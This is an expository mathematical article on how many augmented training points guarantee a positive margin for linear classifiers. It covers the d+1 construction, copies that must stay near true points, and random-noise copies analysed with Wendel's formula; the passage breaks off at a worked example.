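# Data augmentation, margin and adversarial robustness: how many added training points a guarantee requires

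## What is a classifier's margin, and why might adding training points increase it?

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. Someone training an image classifier may add shifted, mirrored or recoloured copies of each photograph, or copies with random noise in the pixels, and give each copy its original's label. Augmentation is routine in computer vision, where it tends to improve both accuracy on new images and resistance to small changes to the input.

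A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label, separated by a decision boundary. The margin is the distance from that boundary to the closest training example. A classifier can label every training example correctly and still have a boundary so close to one of them that a tiny change to the example changes its predicted label. Added copies may rule out such classifiers. *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (Rajput, Feng and colleagues, 2019) examines whether augmentation can guarantee a non-zero margin for every classifier that fits the enlarged data, and how many added points the guarantee requires.

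### Classifiers that fit the data

The simplest setting is binary classification. Each input is a vector x of d numbers, for instance the brightness of d pixels, and carries a label y that is either −1 or +1. The original training data S consists of n such labelled inputs, the true points. A classifier f assigns one of the two labels to every possible input. The 0/1 loss charges it 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is any classifier in some allowed class whose total loss on the training data,

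Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

is as small as the class permits. If at least one classifier in the class labels every training point correctly, the ERMs are exactly the classifiers that make no training errors.

Many classifiers usually fit the training set perfectly, and some of them are very poor. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe a classifier that memorises its training set. It returns the stored label for any input it has seen and the negative label for everything else, so its training error is zero. In their example, half of all inputs are positive, and the classifier mislabels essentially all of them. It is also extremely fragile, because almost any movement of a positive training point, however slight, changes the answer to negative.

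Restricting the class of classifiers excludes this kind of memorising. A linear classifier computes ⟨w, x⟩ + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant, and outputs the sign of the result. Its boundary, the set of inputs where the result is zero, is a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3 and a hyperplane in general. If a hyperplane separates the positive points from the negative points, it is called a linear separator and the data are linearly separable.

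Much of the later reasoning uses convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The hull of two points is a line segment, and the hull of three points that do not lie on one line is a filled triangle. If a set of points lies on one side of a hyperplane, so does its whole hull, because the value of ⟨w, x⟩ + b at a weighted average is the same weighted average of its values at the points, and an average of non-negative numbers cannot be negative. Conversely, Yu (2021) states in the course notes *Support Vector Machines (SVM)* that whenever the hulls of the two classes do not meet, some hyperplane lies strictly between them.

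### Margin and adversarial perturbations

The distance from a point x to the hyperplane of a linear classifier h is |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. To see why, start at x and walk along the direction of w, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane. Each unit of distance changes ⟨w, x⟩ + b by ‖w‖, so the value reaches zero after exactly that many units, and by Pythagoras every slanting route is longer. The margin of a separator h on S is the smallest of these distances over the true points,

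γ(h, S) = min over (x, y) in S of |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖,

with γ(h, S) = −∞ if h does not separate S. The max-margin γ* is the largest value of γ(h, S) that any linear separator achieves. Yu shows that it equals half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes, and that the best hyperplane cuts the shortest segment between the hulls at its midpoint and at a right angle.

Interest in the margin grew with the discovery of adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change could make an image network misclassify a picture, and that the same change often made a second network trained on different data misclassify it too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described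 the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". The US standards institute, NIST (2025), now classes the deliberate use of such inputs against a deployed system as an evasion attack.

These distances can be very short. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. They proved that for a typical input x with d coordinates, some change of length about ‖x‖/√d will, with high probability, flip the network's answer. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is roughly 150,000, so the change is about 0.25% of the length of x, up to a constant factor. The theorem describes what is typical of the architecture before training and does not cover how training affects it.

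Margin and resistance to such changes are the same thing on the training data. Suppose a linear separator has margin m on S, and someone adds to a true point x a perturbation δ of Euclidean (ℓ2) length less than m. Then

y(⟨w, x + δ⟩ + b) ≥ m‖w‖ − ‖δ‖‖w‖ > 0,

so the label stays correct. In the other direction, take the true point nearest the boundary, move it straight to the boundary and then a hair further. The label flips, and the total movement exceeds m by as little as one likes. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, accordingly read the margin as the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, which makes the max-margin separator the most robust linear separator against ℓ2 perturbations of the training points. The equivalence covers the n points in S and nothing else. An input that was not in the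 training set may lie anywhere, including on the boundary, and whether a training margin helps there depends on how new inputs are distributed.

### Two points in the plane

Take a data set with one negative point at (−1, 0) and one positive point at (1, 0). Each hull is a single point, the distance between them is 2, and so γ* = 1. The vertical line through the origin achieves it. (An unseen input at (0.01, 5) would still sit only a hundredth of a unit from that line.)

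Many other lines also separate the two points. The vertical line through (0.9, 0) has margin 0.1, and the one through (0.999, 0) has margin 0.001. All of these lines make zero training errors, so they are all ERMs, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

Whether the limiting case, the vertical line through (1, 0), counts as a separator depends on convention. Rajput and colleagues require ⟨w, x⟩ + b ≥ 0 at positive points and ≤ 0 at negative ones, so a point on the boundary counts as correctly labelled whichever label it has. Under this rule, the line through (1, 0) is an ERM with margin zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, like Charles and colleagues, use strict inequalities, which exclude it.

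The counting results depend on whether separation is defined with strict inequalities or allows points to lie on the hyperplane. With strict inequalities, every separator of a finite data set has a positive margin, however small, so every ERM trivially has one too. If points may lie on the hyperplane, the margin can be zero, and asking whether every ERM has a positive margin then tests whether the ERMs' margins are bounded away from zero. Allowing contact also keeps a data set separable when points with opposite labels lie on the same hyperplane, an arrangement that turns out to be useful.

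Every separable data set with both labels present, not just these two points, has a separator with zero margin. We can find one by sliding any separator parallel to itself until it meets a true point, where it still separates the data.

### What added points do

Let S' be a set of artificial labelled points, the augmented points, and let the learner fit S and S' together. The worst-case margin is

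α(S, S') = min of γ(h, S) over all linear separators h of S ∪ S',

with α(S, S') = −∞ if no separator exists. The classifier has to fit the added points, but their own distance to the boundary does not count, and the boundary may touch them. Every added point is one more condition on h. Adding points can therefore remove separators and can never create one, so the smallest margin among those that remain either stays where it was or rises, until none remain. For the two bare points above, α = 0.

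We now add three positive points at (1.5, 0), (0.75, 0.43) and (0.75, −0.43), which form an equilateral triangle around (1, 0), each at distance r = 0.5 from it. Any line through (1, 0) leaves at least one corner on each side, so it mislabels an added point and is no longer an ERM. A separator must keep the whole triangle on its positive side, because the triangle is the convex hull of points with the same label. The triangle contains a disc of radius 0.25 around (1, 0), so no separator can come closer than 0.25 to (1, 0).

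The worst-case margin is still zero, because the vertical line through the negative point (−1, 0) fits all the other points. Adding a mirror-image triangle of negative points around (−1, 0) rules out that line too. With all six points, α is 0.25, attained by the vertical line along the near side of either triangle.

Larger triangles guarantee a larger margin until they overlap. In this arrangement α = r/2, so r = 1 gives a guaranteed margin of 0.5 and r = 1.9 gives 0.95. At r = 2 the facing sides of the two triangles meet on the vertical axis, where points with opposite labels coincide. The data are still separable only because of the convention on touching, the vertical axis is the only separator, and α = 1. If r is any larger, the triangles overlap, no line separates the data, and α drops to −∞. The triangles' orientation also matters. If a corner of each points at the other, they overlap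 as soon as r exceeds 1, so α can reach only 0.5. Choosing the better orientation required knowing in advance which way the widest gap between the classes runs.

That α stopped at 1 in this example is no accident, since α(S, S') ≤ γ* for every choice of S'. The proof takes two lines:

- If no h separates S ∪ S', then α(S, S') = −∞ and there is nothing to prove.
- Otherwise any h that separates S ∪ S' also separates S, so γ(h, S) ≤ γ* by the definition of γ*, and the minimum over such h is no larger.

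Augmentation can thus force a careless learner up to the margin that the best linear separator already had, and no further.

### Why the guarantee has to cover every ERM

For linear classifiers, augmentation isn't needed to get a large margin, because quadratic programming can compute the max-margin separator directly and efficiently. Rajput and colleagues accept this and treat the linear case as a starting point. No comparable method exists for general nonlinear classifiers, and they remark that if the task were simple for neural networks, adversarial examples would not be a problem. Even measuring the margin is hard for deep networks. *Does simple trump complex?*, a 2025 comparison of robustness methods for these networks, uses the same definition of margin, the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, but *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma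 via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) notes that its exact value is intractable to compute. Augmentation doesn't require this computation, and because it changes only the data, one can apply it to any model.

The definition of α takes the minimum over all separators for the same reason. In the conference slides of the same title, Feng, Charles and colleagues treat the learner as a black box that outputs any classifier fitting its training set. If even the worst such classifier has a large margin, the data alone ensure it, and the guarantee holds regardless of the software, starting point or settings. If the analysis assumed an algorithm that tends to produce large margins by itself, we could not tell how much of the result was due to the added points. Learning theory often uses the same standard. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state their basic error bound for a finite class for every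 ERM hypothesis.

Requiring a guarantee for every ERM is a strict standard, since real training is not designed to pick the worst separator. On separable data, gradient descent with a suitable loss even tends towards the max-margin separator, though sometimes very slowly. A particular training run may therefore reach a good margin with far fewer added points than the guarantee requires.

The number of added points needed depends on the dimension, d. A brute-force scheme, known as an ε-net, fills the ball around each true point with copies until every spot in the ball has one nearby. Feng and colleagues mention this scheme but set it aside because the number of copies grows exponentially with d. The triangles above used just three copies per true point in two dimensions, which suggests that far fewer copies can be enough if they are placed carefully.

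## What is the smallest number of added points that guarantees a margin for a linear classifier?

Rajput and colleagues prove that d + 1 is the smallest number of added points that can guarantee a margin in d dimensions, provided the points are well placed. Their d + 1 points give every separator the largest available margin, γ*, but placing them requires knowing the hyperplane that achieves it. Ordinary augmentation makes copies that stay close to the original examples, and with that restriction some data sets need at least one copy of every point in a class, even in two dimensions.

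For the 224 by 224 colour images mentioned earlier, d is 150,528, so adding fewer than 150,529 images does not guarantee that a linear classifier will have a nonzero margin.

### Why d added points are never enough

If S contains both labels and S' has at most d points, then α(S, S') ≤ 0, regardless of where the added points lie or how many true points there are. Either no hyperplane separates the enlarged data, or some separating hyperplane passes through a true point.

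A hyperplane in d dimensions has d degrees of freedom; a line in the plane, for example, has two, its direction and its position. Each added point restricts the hyperplane on one side only, so even d of them cannot determine it. Rajput and colleagues use induction on the number of true points to find the separator that touches one of them, but one can also construct it directly.

1. *Lift the points.* Write a separator as a single vector z = (w, b) of d + 1 numbers, and turn each labelled point (x, y) into the vector u = (yx, y), which also has d + 1 numbers. Then ⟨u, z⟩ = y(⟨w, x⟩ + b), so the separator labels the point correctly exactly when ⟨u, z⟩ ≥ 0. Call this number the value of z at the point. The negative point (−1, 0), for instance, becomes (1, 0, −1). The vertical axis, with the positive side on the right, is z = (1, 0, 0), and its value at that point is 1.

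2. *View the separators as a cone.* Every true or added point puts one inequality on z. The vectors that satisfy all of them form a cone, which means that sums and positive multiples of its members also belong to it. We need a non-zero member whose value at some true point is zero.

3. *Turn the hyperplane.* Start from any separator z. If its value at some true point is already zero, there is nothing left to do, so suppose all the true values are positive. There are at most d added points and z has d + 1 coordinates, so some non-zero vector q has value zero at every added point. Replacing z by z + tq changes none of the values at the added points. Choose the sign of q so that at least one true value falls as t grows, and stop when the first of them reaches zero. The hyperplane now touches a true point and has crossed no added point. (If q has value zero at all the true points too, then q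 itself is a hyperplane through every point, with margin zero.)

4. *Deal with the exception.* This fails if q is a multiple of z, because z + tq may then shrink to the zero vector. If another choice of q exists, use that. If none does, the hyperplane passes through all the added points, there are exactly d of them, and their lifted vectors are linearly independent. Some vector p then has value 1 at every added point. Subtracting a large multiple of z from p leaves those values alone and makes p negative at a true point. Moving from z to z + tp lifts the hyperplane off all the added points at once, towards the side where their labels stay correct, until it touches a true point.

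5. *Check that the result is a hyperplane.* The new vector (w′, b′) is not zero, but w′ alone might be. In that case a positive true point would require b′ ≥ 0 and a negative one b′ ≤ 0, so b′ would be zero as well, which is a contradiction.

The earlier two-point example, with a negative point at (−1, 0) and a positive one at (1, 0), shows the exception in step 4. If we add positive points at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the vertical axis separates the data and passes through both added points. If we slide this line to the left, both added points stay on the positive side and the line still separates the data until it reaches (−1, 0), so the worst-case margin is still zero.

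### Reaching the largest margin with d + 1 points

A negative point at (0, 0), between the two positive ones, blocks that slide. For a line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0, the three added points now require

w₂ + b ≥ 0, −w₂ + b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0.

Adding the first two inequalities gives b ≥ 0, so b = 0, and then w₂ must also be zero. The only line left is the vertical axis, and the true points determine which side is positive. Its margin is 1, which equals γ*. The two triangles used earlier needed six points and had to reach r = 2 to force the same margin.

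In general, let H* be the max-margin hyperplane of S. Rajput and colleagues place d positive points on H*, spread out so that no other hyperplane contains them all, and one negative point inside their convex hull. The negative point is then a weighted average of the d positive points, with all weights positive. For any separator of the enlarged data, ⟨w, x⟩ + b is at least zero at each added positive point and at most zero at the added negative point. Its value at the negative point is the weighted average of its values at the d positive points, so that average must be zero. Since all the weights are positive, each of those d values is also zero. The separator therefore contains all d points, so it is H*. The construction also works with the added points' labels swapped.

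The count d + 1 also follows from a theorem that Hare and Song (2015), in *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets*, trace to C. Davis (1954). If every vector in a k-dimensional space is a sum of non-negative multiples of vectors from some set, that set contains at least k + 1 vectors. The added points lie on H*, so when they are lifted as in the proof above, their vectors are all perpendicular to z*, the vector that describes H*, and therefore lie in a space of dimension d. The points force the separator to be H* exactly when every vector in that space is a sum of non-negative multiples of the lifted vectors. Otherwise, some small tilt of H* would still satisfy the constraint from every added point.

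### What happens if points may not lie on the boundary

The construction works only if points with opposite labels can lie on the same hyperplane. Strictly separating the three added points in the example would require w₂ + b > 0, −w₂ + b > 0 and b < 0. The first two inequalities imply b > 0, which contradicts the third, so no line strictly separates the points. Geometrically, (0, 0) lies on the segment between (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the convex hulls of the two classes intersect.

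The difference matters because Rajput and colleagues introduce the learner with the 0/1 loss, under which a classifier gives each point one definite label, and only later define separation in a way that lets points lie on the line. If the 0/1 loss is taken literally, the example fails. Every line mislabels at least one of the five points, so any line with a single error is an ERM. One such line is the vertical line through (−0.999, 0), which mislabels only (0, 0) and has a margin of 0.001.

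The same distinction appears in research on machine teaching, which studies how a teacher can choose training data to make a learner adopt a target classifier. In *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that minimises the perceptron loss max(−y⟨w, x⟩, 0). A point on the boundary has zero loss with either label. For hyperplanes through the origin in d dimensions, they build a training set of d + 1 points that leaves only the target: d points on the hyperplane and one off it to show which side is positive. Letting the hyperplane move away from the origin adds a dimension, so Rajput and colleagues need d + 1 points on the hyperplane, while their true points determine which side is positive. For a threshold on a line, both constructions put two points at the threshold, one with each label. Kumar and colleagues note that if the teacher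 may use only consistent labels, the number of points required is infinite.

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, explain that a learner that may return any consistent threshold can choose any value between the closest negative and positive examples. A finite training set always leaves a gap between those examples, so it cannot determine the threshold exactly. Similarly, no finite S' can force a margin of exactly γ* under strict separation, because a strict separator of finitely many points still strictly separates them after a small enough shift.

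It can come very close, though. Move the three added points a small distance η off the vertical axis, each to its own side, so that the positive points are at (η, 1) and (η, −1) and the negative one is at (−η, 0). The axis now separates all five points strictly. Other lines do too, and we need the worst of them. Scale each line so that w₁ = 1. The added points then require

|w₂| − η ≤ b ≤ η,

which allows w₂ to be at most 2η in size. The distances from the true points to the line are (1 + b)/√(1 + w₂²) and (1 − b)/√(1 + w₂²). The smallest possible value occurs at b = η and |w₂| = 2η, so

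α = (1 − η)/√(1 + 4η²).

Strict separators can come arbitrarily close to this value. It is about 0.883 for η = 0.1 and about 0.990 for η = 0.01, so the repair reduces the margin by roughly η. The reduction is this small because the positive points are far apart compared with η. If they were at (0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, −0.01) instead, the line could tilt steeply between them and the negative point, and the guaranteed margin would fall to 0.44.

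*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes the same repair in one dimension. A teacher who knows the threshold places a negative example on one side of it and a positive example on the other, at most ε apart. Any learner consistent with both examples then estimates the threshold to within ε, so two examples are enough however small ε is.

The lower bound also holds under the changed convention. Suppose at most d points have been added and the data are strictly separable. The proof above gives a separator z′ that touches a true point. Adding a small positive multiple of any strict separator to z′ produces another strict separator, whose margin is positive but can be made arbitrarily small. So d or fewer added points cannot keep the margins away from zero.

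### Why the construction is not a practical recipe

Placing the d + 1 points requires already having H*. Rajput and colleagues state this requirement next to the theorem in their conference slides and add, "Beats the purpose!" Anyone who has H* can use it as the classifier without training.

Zhu and colleagues also ask, about machine teaching in general, why anyone would construct training data when they already know the target. They answer that some teachers can reach the learner only through data. A geologist who can classify rocks cannot transfer the skill directly to a student and has to choose good specimens. An attacker who wants to shift a spam filter's threshold may be able to influence it only through the emails it trains on. Someone augmenting a data set to make their own model robust isn't limited in this way, because they control the model, but they don't know the target.

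A teacher who knows the target classifier would rarely need d + 1 points, because most learners don't return an arbitrary separator. A hard-margin support vector machine always returns the max-margin hyperplane. Zhu and colleagues point out that two examples are enough to teach it any hyperplane in any number of dimensions, provided the hyperplane perpendicularly bisects the segment between them. Liu and Zhu find that two examples also determine the decision boundary of regularised logistic regression.

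The added points would also be odd training examples. For a classifier of cats and dogs, they would all be images exactly on the best boundary between the classes, all labelled "cat" except one in the middle labelled "dog". They need not resemble any image in the original data. Practical augmentation instead alters one example at a time and computes nothing about the data set as a whole.

### Copies that must stay near the true points

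Suppose every added point must lie within a distance r of a true point with the same label. Rajput and colleagues prove that for any r, n and m, there is a data set with n positive and m negative points for which adding fewer than n positive points leaves α at zero, no matter how many negative points are added.

The proof places the positive points on the parabola y = x², where y is now the vertical coordinate. For r = 1, the first point has x = 3, and each later x is 4 more than twice the previous one. The first three points are (3, 9), (10, 100) and (24, 576). Suppose there is a single negative point far below them, at (0, −1000).

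The tangent to the parabola at x = s is the line y = 2sx − s². Another point (t, t²) on the parabola lies t² − 2st + s² = (t − s)² above this line. Dividing this vertical gap by √(1 + 4s²) gives the perpendicular distance. For example, the point (3, 9) is 49/√401, or about 2.45, from the tangent at x = 10. All the distances are as follows.

| Tangent at | Distance to (3, 9) | Distance to (10, 100) | Distance to (24, 576) | Distance to (0, −1000) |
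|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 0 | 8.06 | 72.5 | 163 |
| x = 10 | 2.45 | 0 | 9.79 | 44.9 |
| x = 24 | 9.19 | 4.08 | 0 | 8.83 |

Each tangent touches one positive point, and the other two positive points lie above it and the negative point below it, all at distances greater than 1. Suppose we add any number of copies of (3, 9), (24, 576) and (0, −1000), each within distance 1 of its original, but no copies of (10, 100). The tangent at x = 10 still separates all the points and still passes through (10, 100), so α = 0. The same happens if the point without copies is (3, 9) or (24, 576) instead.

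The best separator of these four points has a margin of about 504, half the distance from (0, −1000) to (3, 9). The classes are therefore much farther apart than r, but the copies still guarantee no margin until every positive point has a copy.

The spacing rule ensures that the pattern continues. If neighbouring points are at s and 2s + 4, the tangent at the later point passes the earlier one at a horizontal distance of (s + 4)²/(4s + 8), which is never less than 2. The tangents are steep enough that the perpendicular distance is more than half the horizontal one, so it always exceeds 1. A larger r only requires wider spacing. In more than two dimensions, we can keep the points in a plane and extend each tangent line at right angles to that plane, which gives a hyperplane at the same distances from the points. In one dimension the claim fails for n > 1, because only the innermost point of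 each class can touch a separator.

The theorem counts the points of one class, but Rajput and colleagues summarize it as showing that |S'| ≥ |S| is necessary. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, since it doesn't require copies of the negative points. Replacing the single negative point with three on the upside-down parabola y = −x² − 1300, at the same values of x, is enough to establish it. Each tangent to the upper parabola at a positive point then passes well above all three negative points, and by symmetry each tangent to the lower parabola at a negative point passes well below all the positive ones, so all six points need a copy.

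### Which points need a copy

This is a worst case, designed so that a separator can touch every positive point. In other data sets, many points may need no copy. If a true point lies inside the convex hull of its own class, at distance ρ from the hull's boundary, every separator is already at least ρ away from it.

Some corners of the hull are also safe, because other points in their class prevent any separator from passing through them. Suppose the parabola example had another positive point at (25, 1500). The segment from there to (0, −1000) passes through (12, 200), which is inside the triangle formed by the other three positive points. A line through (25, 1500) with (0, −1000) on its negative side would put (12, 200) on the negative side too, so it would misclassify at least one of those three points. Points that lie close together can also share copies, since the copies of one may surround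 its neighbours.

When a class does need a copy of every point, one copy of each can be enough if the class fills out all d dimensions. Each copy is moved directly away from a centre c inside the hull, in proportion to its distance from c. The copies then form an enlarged version of the hull, with all the true points strictly inside. If the original hull contains a ball of radius h around c, and its farthest point is at distance R from c, then copies that move by at most r can guarantee that class a margin of rh/R, provided the enlarged hulls of the two classes do not overlap. Moving copies in random directions is a less efficient use of added points.

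The hull of a class with d or fewer points has fewer than d dimensions, so one copy per point may be too few. In the two-point example, with one point in each class, this gives only two copies, which is below the lower bound of d + 1. Surrounding every point separately, as with the triangles, takes d + 1 copies per point but works for any data whose class hulls are a positive distance apart, provided r is small enough.

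In high dimensions, few points are likely to lie inside the convex hull of the others. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, collect results on how often a new sample falls inside the hull of earlier ones. For points drawn uniformly from a ball, the chance tends to zero as the dimension d grows unless the number of earlier samples exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is around 10¹³ at d = 100. By a related theorem, if the number of training points exceeds d by only a fixed amount, then for large d almost certainly none of them lies in the hull of the others.

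The pattern is similar for real images. Balestriero and colleagues took features of ImageNet photographs from a trained image network and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training set. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. These hulls used training images from all classes. A linear separator depends on the hull of each class separately, which can't contain more test images than the combined hull.

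## How much margin does random noise give, and how many noisy copies does it take?

If most true points need their own copies, random noise is the simplest way to make them, because it requires no knowledge of the other points or of the best hyperplane. Rajput and colleagues analyse a model that adds N copies of each of the n true points, or nN points in all. Each copy is the true point plus a displacement of fixed length r in a uniformly random direction.

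About 2d copies surround a point half the time, which guarantees some margin there. The size of that margin depends mostly on r. If r is close to γ*, getting a margin close to γ* takes exponentially many copies in d. If r is roughly √(d/ln N) times γ*, d² copies per point guarantee a constant fraction of γ*, and fewer can be enough. If r is much larger than that, no linear classifier fits the data.

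### Random directions are nearly perpendicular to any fixed one

For a linear separator, how far a noisy copy moves towards the boundary depends only on the component of its displacement perpendicular to the boundary. If the displacement has length r, the squares of its d components add up to r², and by symmetry each square averages r²/d. A typical component is therefore about r/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so noise of length r typically moves the image only about r/388 towards the boundary, in a direction within a fraction of a degree of parallel to it.

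Slicing the sphere shows how rare the exceptions are. In d dimensions, a cut through a sphere of radius 1 at height t above the centre, measured along the fixed direction, is a sphere with one dimension fewer and radius √(1 − t²). Its size is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2). After adjusting for the slant of the surface, the density for the height of a random point is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so all heights are equally likely. In 100 dimensions the exponent is 48.5, and the density falls to 61% of its value at height 0 by height 0.1, 1% by height 0.3 and less than a millionth by height 0.5.

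The part of the sphere above height h is a spherical cap. A random displacement of length r has a component of at least h in the fixed direction with probability at most

e^(−dh²/2r²).

We can prove this for r = 1 by joining the cap to the centre of the sphere to make a solid cone. The cone takes up the same share of the ball's volume as the cap does of its surface. If h is at most 1/√2, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − h²), centred at height h. The cone's share of the volume is therefore at most (1 − h²)^(d/2), which is at most e^(−dh²/2). For larger h, a different small ball gives the same bound.

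The same geometry makes random noise a weak attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the distance to the boundary to change a linear classifier's answer. For augmentation, this means that a single noisy copy barely constrains the boundary, but copies can stay on the correct side even when the noise is much longer than the margin.

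### How many copies surround a point

If a true point lies in the interior of the convex hull of its noisy copies, no separator can pass through it. Otherwise, some hyperplane through the point has all the copies on one side.

Wendel calculated how likely this is in the early 1960s. Suppose the noise is symmetric, so that a displacement z is as likely as −z, and suppose any d displacements are linearly independent. The probability that N copies fail to surround their original is then

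(1/2^(N−1)) · Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d − 1,

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) expresses it as a coin-tossing probability, the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With N = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses, and d − 1 or fewer heads is exactly as likely as d or more. So 2d copies surround the point with probability one half.

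The proof, which *From bocce to positivity* (2014) presents in elementary terms, comes down to counting regions:

1. Draw the N displacements but leave their signs open. There are 2^N ways to choose the signs, all equally likely.
2. Copies fail to surround the point if some direction v has a positive inner product with every signed displacement. Each v picks out one choice of signs in this way.
3. Draw the N hyperplanes perpendicular to the displacements. They cut space into regions, and two directions v pick out the same signs exactly when they are in the same region.
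4. The number of failing sign choices therefore equals the number of regions, which a formula due to Schläfli gives as 2·Σ C(N−1, k) over the same range of k. Dividing by 2^N gives the probability.

In the plane, N lines through a point make 2N regions, so the failure probability is N/2^(N−1). Three random copies surround their original with probability 1/4 and four with probability 1/2, whereas the three corners of the triangle used earlier always surround it. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) gives a new proof of the formula, which again uses the fact that the number of failing sign choices is the same for all positions of the points outside an exceptional set. This is why the failure probability depends only on the symmetry of the noise, not on its exact distribution.

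In high dimensions, the change from failure to success is sharp. With d = 100, the chance of surrounding the point is below 0.1% at 160 copies, 50% at 200 and about 99.5% at 240. According to *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023), the change happens where N/d differs from 2 by at most a constant multiple of 1/√d, and the error in Wendel's formula is exponentially small for some discrete kinds of noise.

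A different noise distribution would not lower the threshold. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, extend a theorem of Wagner and Welzl to show that independent copies from any distribution surround a point with at most the probability given by Wendel's formula, provided that d copies never surround it. They also prove a bound which implies that, for symmetric continuous noise, 6d copies surround the point with probability greater than 1 − 2^(−d). Random placement thus needs about twice the d + 1 copies of a designed simplex to succeed half the time, and at most about six times as many to succeed almost always.

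For an isolated true point, 2d is also close to the number needed for any margin. If the opposite class is far away in one direction, it restricts the separators through the point as one more copy would, which lowers the threshold from 2d to 2d − 1. Other points of the same class can reduce the number further, as in the earlier examples with points inside the hull.

### A ceiling on the margin

Surrounding a point guarantees a positive margin but not a large one. Rajput and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

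α(S, S') ≤ r · √((2 ln|S'| + 2 ln(1/δ)) / d),

where δ is now an allowed probability of failure. To find a separator with a margin this small, start from the max-margin hyperplane H* and slide it towards one class until it is at distance h from the nearest true point. Every true point is still on the correct side. A copy can be on the wrong side only if its displacement has a component greater than h towards the hyperplane, and for each copy the cap bound makes the probability of that at most e^(−dh²/2r²). The chance that any of the |S'| copies does so is at most |S'| times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for h gives the formula.

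The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of copies, so large increases in that number have little effect. For the bound to allow a margin of r/2, |S'| has to exceed δ·e^(d/8). In 100 dimensions, e^(d/8) is about 268,000, which is manageable. A 32 by 32 colour image has d = 3,072, so e^(d/8) is about 10^167, which is more noisy copies than any amount of computing could produce.

### How long the noise can be

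The upper bound on the margin that noise can guarantee is proportional to r, so longer noise vectors could give a larger margin, as long as the augmented data remain separable.

Noise longer than γ* can carry a copy across H*, but it rarely does, because the copy moves only about r/√d in that direction. The cap bound gives each copy a probability of at most e^(−dγ*²/2r²) of crossing. Rajput and colleagues therefore consider noise of length

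r ≤ √(d/(β ln N)) · γ*

and state that, for any β > 1, the augmented data remain separable with probability at least 1 − nN^(1−β). There is a slip in their proof. Putting this r into the cap bound gives a crossing probability of N^(−β/2), while they write N^(−β). The correct guarantee is 1 − nN^(1−β/2), and β has to exceed 2. The permitted length still grows like √(d/ln N), so their main conclusions survive with different constants.

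They also show what happens if r is far too long. Suppose S has just two true points with opposite labels, at distance 2γ* from each other. If the positive point has at least 16d copies and r is at least about 15√d·γ*, the augmented data are not separable, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−d/6). The proof uses Wendel's formula again:

- Each positive copy has at least a 3/8 chance of travelling further than 2γ* in the direction of the negative point. With high probability, 3d or more of the 16d copies do so.
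- Project these 3d copies onto the hyperplane perpendicular to the line through the two true points. They are symmetric about that line in d − 1 dimensions, and by Wendel's formula 3d points almost certainly surround it.
- The hull of the copies therefore contains a point of the line beyond the negative point. The positive true point is on the near side, so the negative point lies inside the positive hull.

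Losing separability also makes learning computationally harder. Kuchelmeister (2024) notes in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* that linear programming efficiently finds a classifier with no training errors when one exists, but minimising the number of errors is NP-complete in general.

### The ball inside the copies

Between these extremes, the copies guarantee a definite margin. Rajput and colleagues prove that there is a constant C such that, if N ≥ Cd and r is short enough to keep the data separable,

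α(S, S') ≥ (1/(2√2)) · √(ln(N/d)/d) · r

with high probability. They get this by showing that the hull of each point's copies contains a ball of that radius around the point, which no separator can enter.

The ball comes from a lemma in Alonso-Gutiérrez (2007), *About the isotropy constant of random convex sets*. If the hull does not contain the ball of radius h, one of its flat faces is closer to the centre than h. With probability one, that face has exactly d copies as its corners, and the other N − d copies all lie on its inner side. This is very unlikely for any particular set of d copies, because each remaining copy has a probability of at least c·e^(−4dh²/r²), for a constant c, of landing beyond the face. There are at most (eN/d)^d such sets. With the radius in the theorem, the expected number of copies beyond each face is of order d·√(N/d), while the logarithm of the number of sets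 is at most d(1 + ln(N/d)). Once N/d is large enough, the first quantity exceeds the second by enough to make the total failure probability less than e^(−d).

The original lemma concerns the hull of random points and their mirror images, and it holds only for N up to d·e^(d/2), where the radius reaches r/4. Rajput and colleagues adapt it to the hull of the points alone but omit the upper limit on N. Their formula cannot hold for every N, because for large enough N it gives a radius greater than r.

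For a worked example, take two true points in d = 100 dimensions with N = 10,000 copies each, and set β = 2. Then

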